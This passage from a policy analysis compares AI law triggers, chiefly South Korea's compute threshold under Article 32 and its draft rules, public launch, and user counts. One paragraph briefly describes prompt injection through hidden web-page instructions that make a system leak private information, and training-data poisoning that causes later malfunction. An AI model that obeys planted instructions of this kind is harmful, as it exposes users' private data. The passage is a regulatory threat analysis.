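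Korea's conditions about technology and impact help reduce over-inclusion. In a few years, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations may be ordinary, and its developer could argue that it no longer uses cutting-edge technology. California's trigger doesn't allow that argument. But adding conditions can't bring in models that the compute threshold misses, so Korea's trigger still leaves out every efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous. The extra conditions also require judgement, which makes it harder for a company to know before training whether the law will apply.

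A company that uses a very large model only internally may well be outside Article 32 too. Shin & Kim explain that the Act regulates AI businesses, and that an AI developer is someone who "develops and provides AI". On a natural reading, a company that never provides its model to anyone doesn't meet that definition.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, called it blunt and wanted oversight based on performance. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* objected that it was so high that very few models would ever meet it. "Ever" is probably too strong, given the forecasts of many more models above 10^26, but some of the most capable models may fall below the threshold.

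The details were still unsettled in August, when BSA commented on a draft notice for applying Article 32. The draft counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, but lets companies leave out computation that didn't "substantially" improve performance, a term it doesn't define. It also gives the full set of duties to anyone whose substantial modification brings a model under Article 32. BSA complains that such a company may know little about the original training, while the original developer, whose model was below the threshold, has no duties under the article. BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but this seems a fair point. BSA asked the ministry to wait for a study group, which it expects to review whether compute is still the right criterion.

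Little evidence yet shows how the trigger works in practice. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commercial Service, reports that the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life.

### What a public launch adds

A launch is easier to verify than any of the other triggers. A regulator can open a website and see that a chatbot is available, but must rely on the company, or on inspectors with access to it, to learn an unreleased model's loss, test results or the cost of the research behind it. Once the model is public, outsiders can also run their own tests without the developer's permission.

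A launch also creates a risk that capability tests can miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide instructions on web pages that make the system reveal private information, or plant messages in its training data that cause it to malfunction later. So many people and organisations would depend on the system that the damage could be severe even if the underlying model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

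For that risk, the number of users matters more than whether a service has launched. China's Interim Measures apply to a public chatbot with ten users as well as to one with ten million. South Korea's law sets a user threshold for a different duty. A foreign AI company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it averages at least a million Korean users a day over three months, or if it passes either of two revenue thresholds. A similar user threshold could trigger safety duties for widely used services, whatever their training compute, though regulators would need the companies' own records to count the users.
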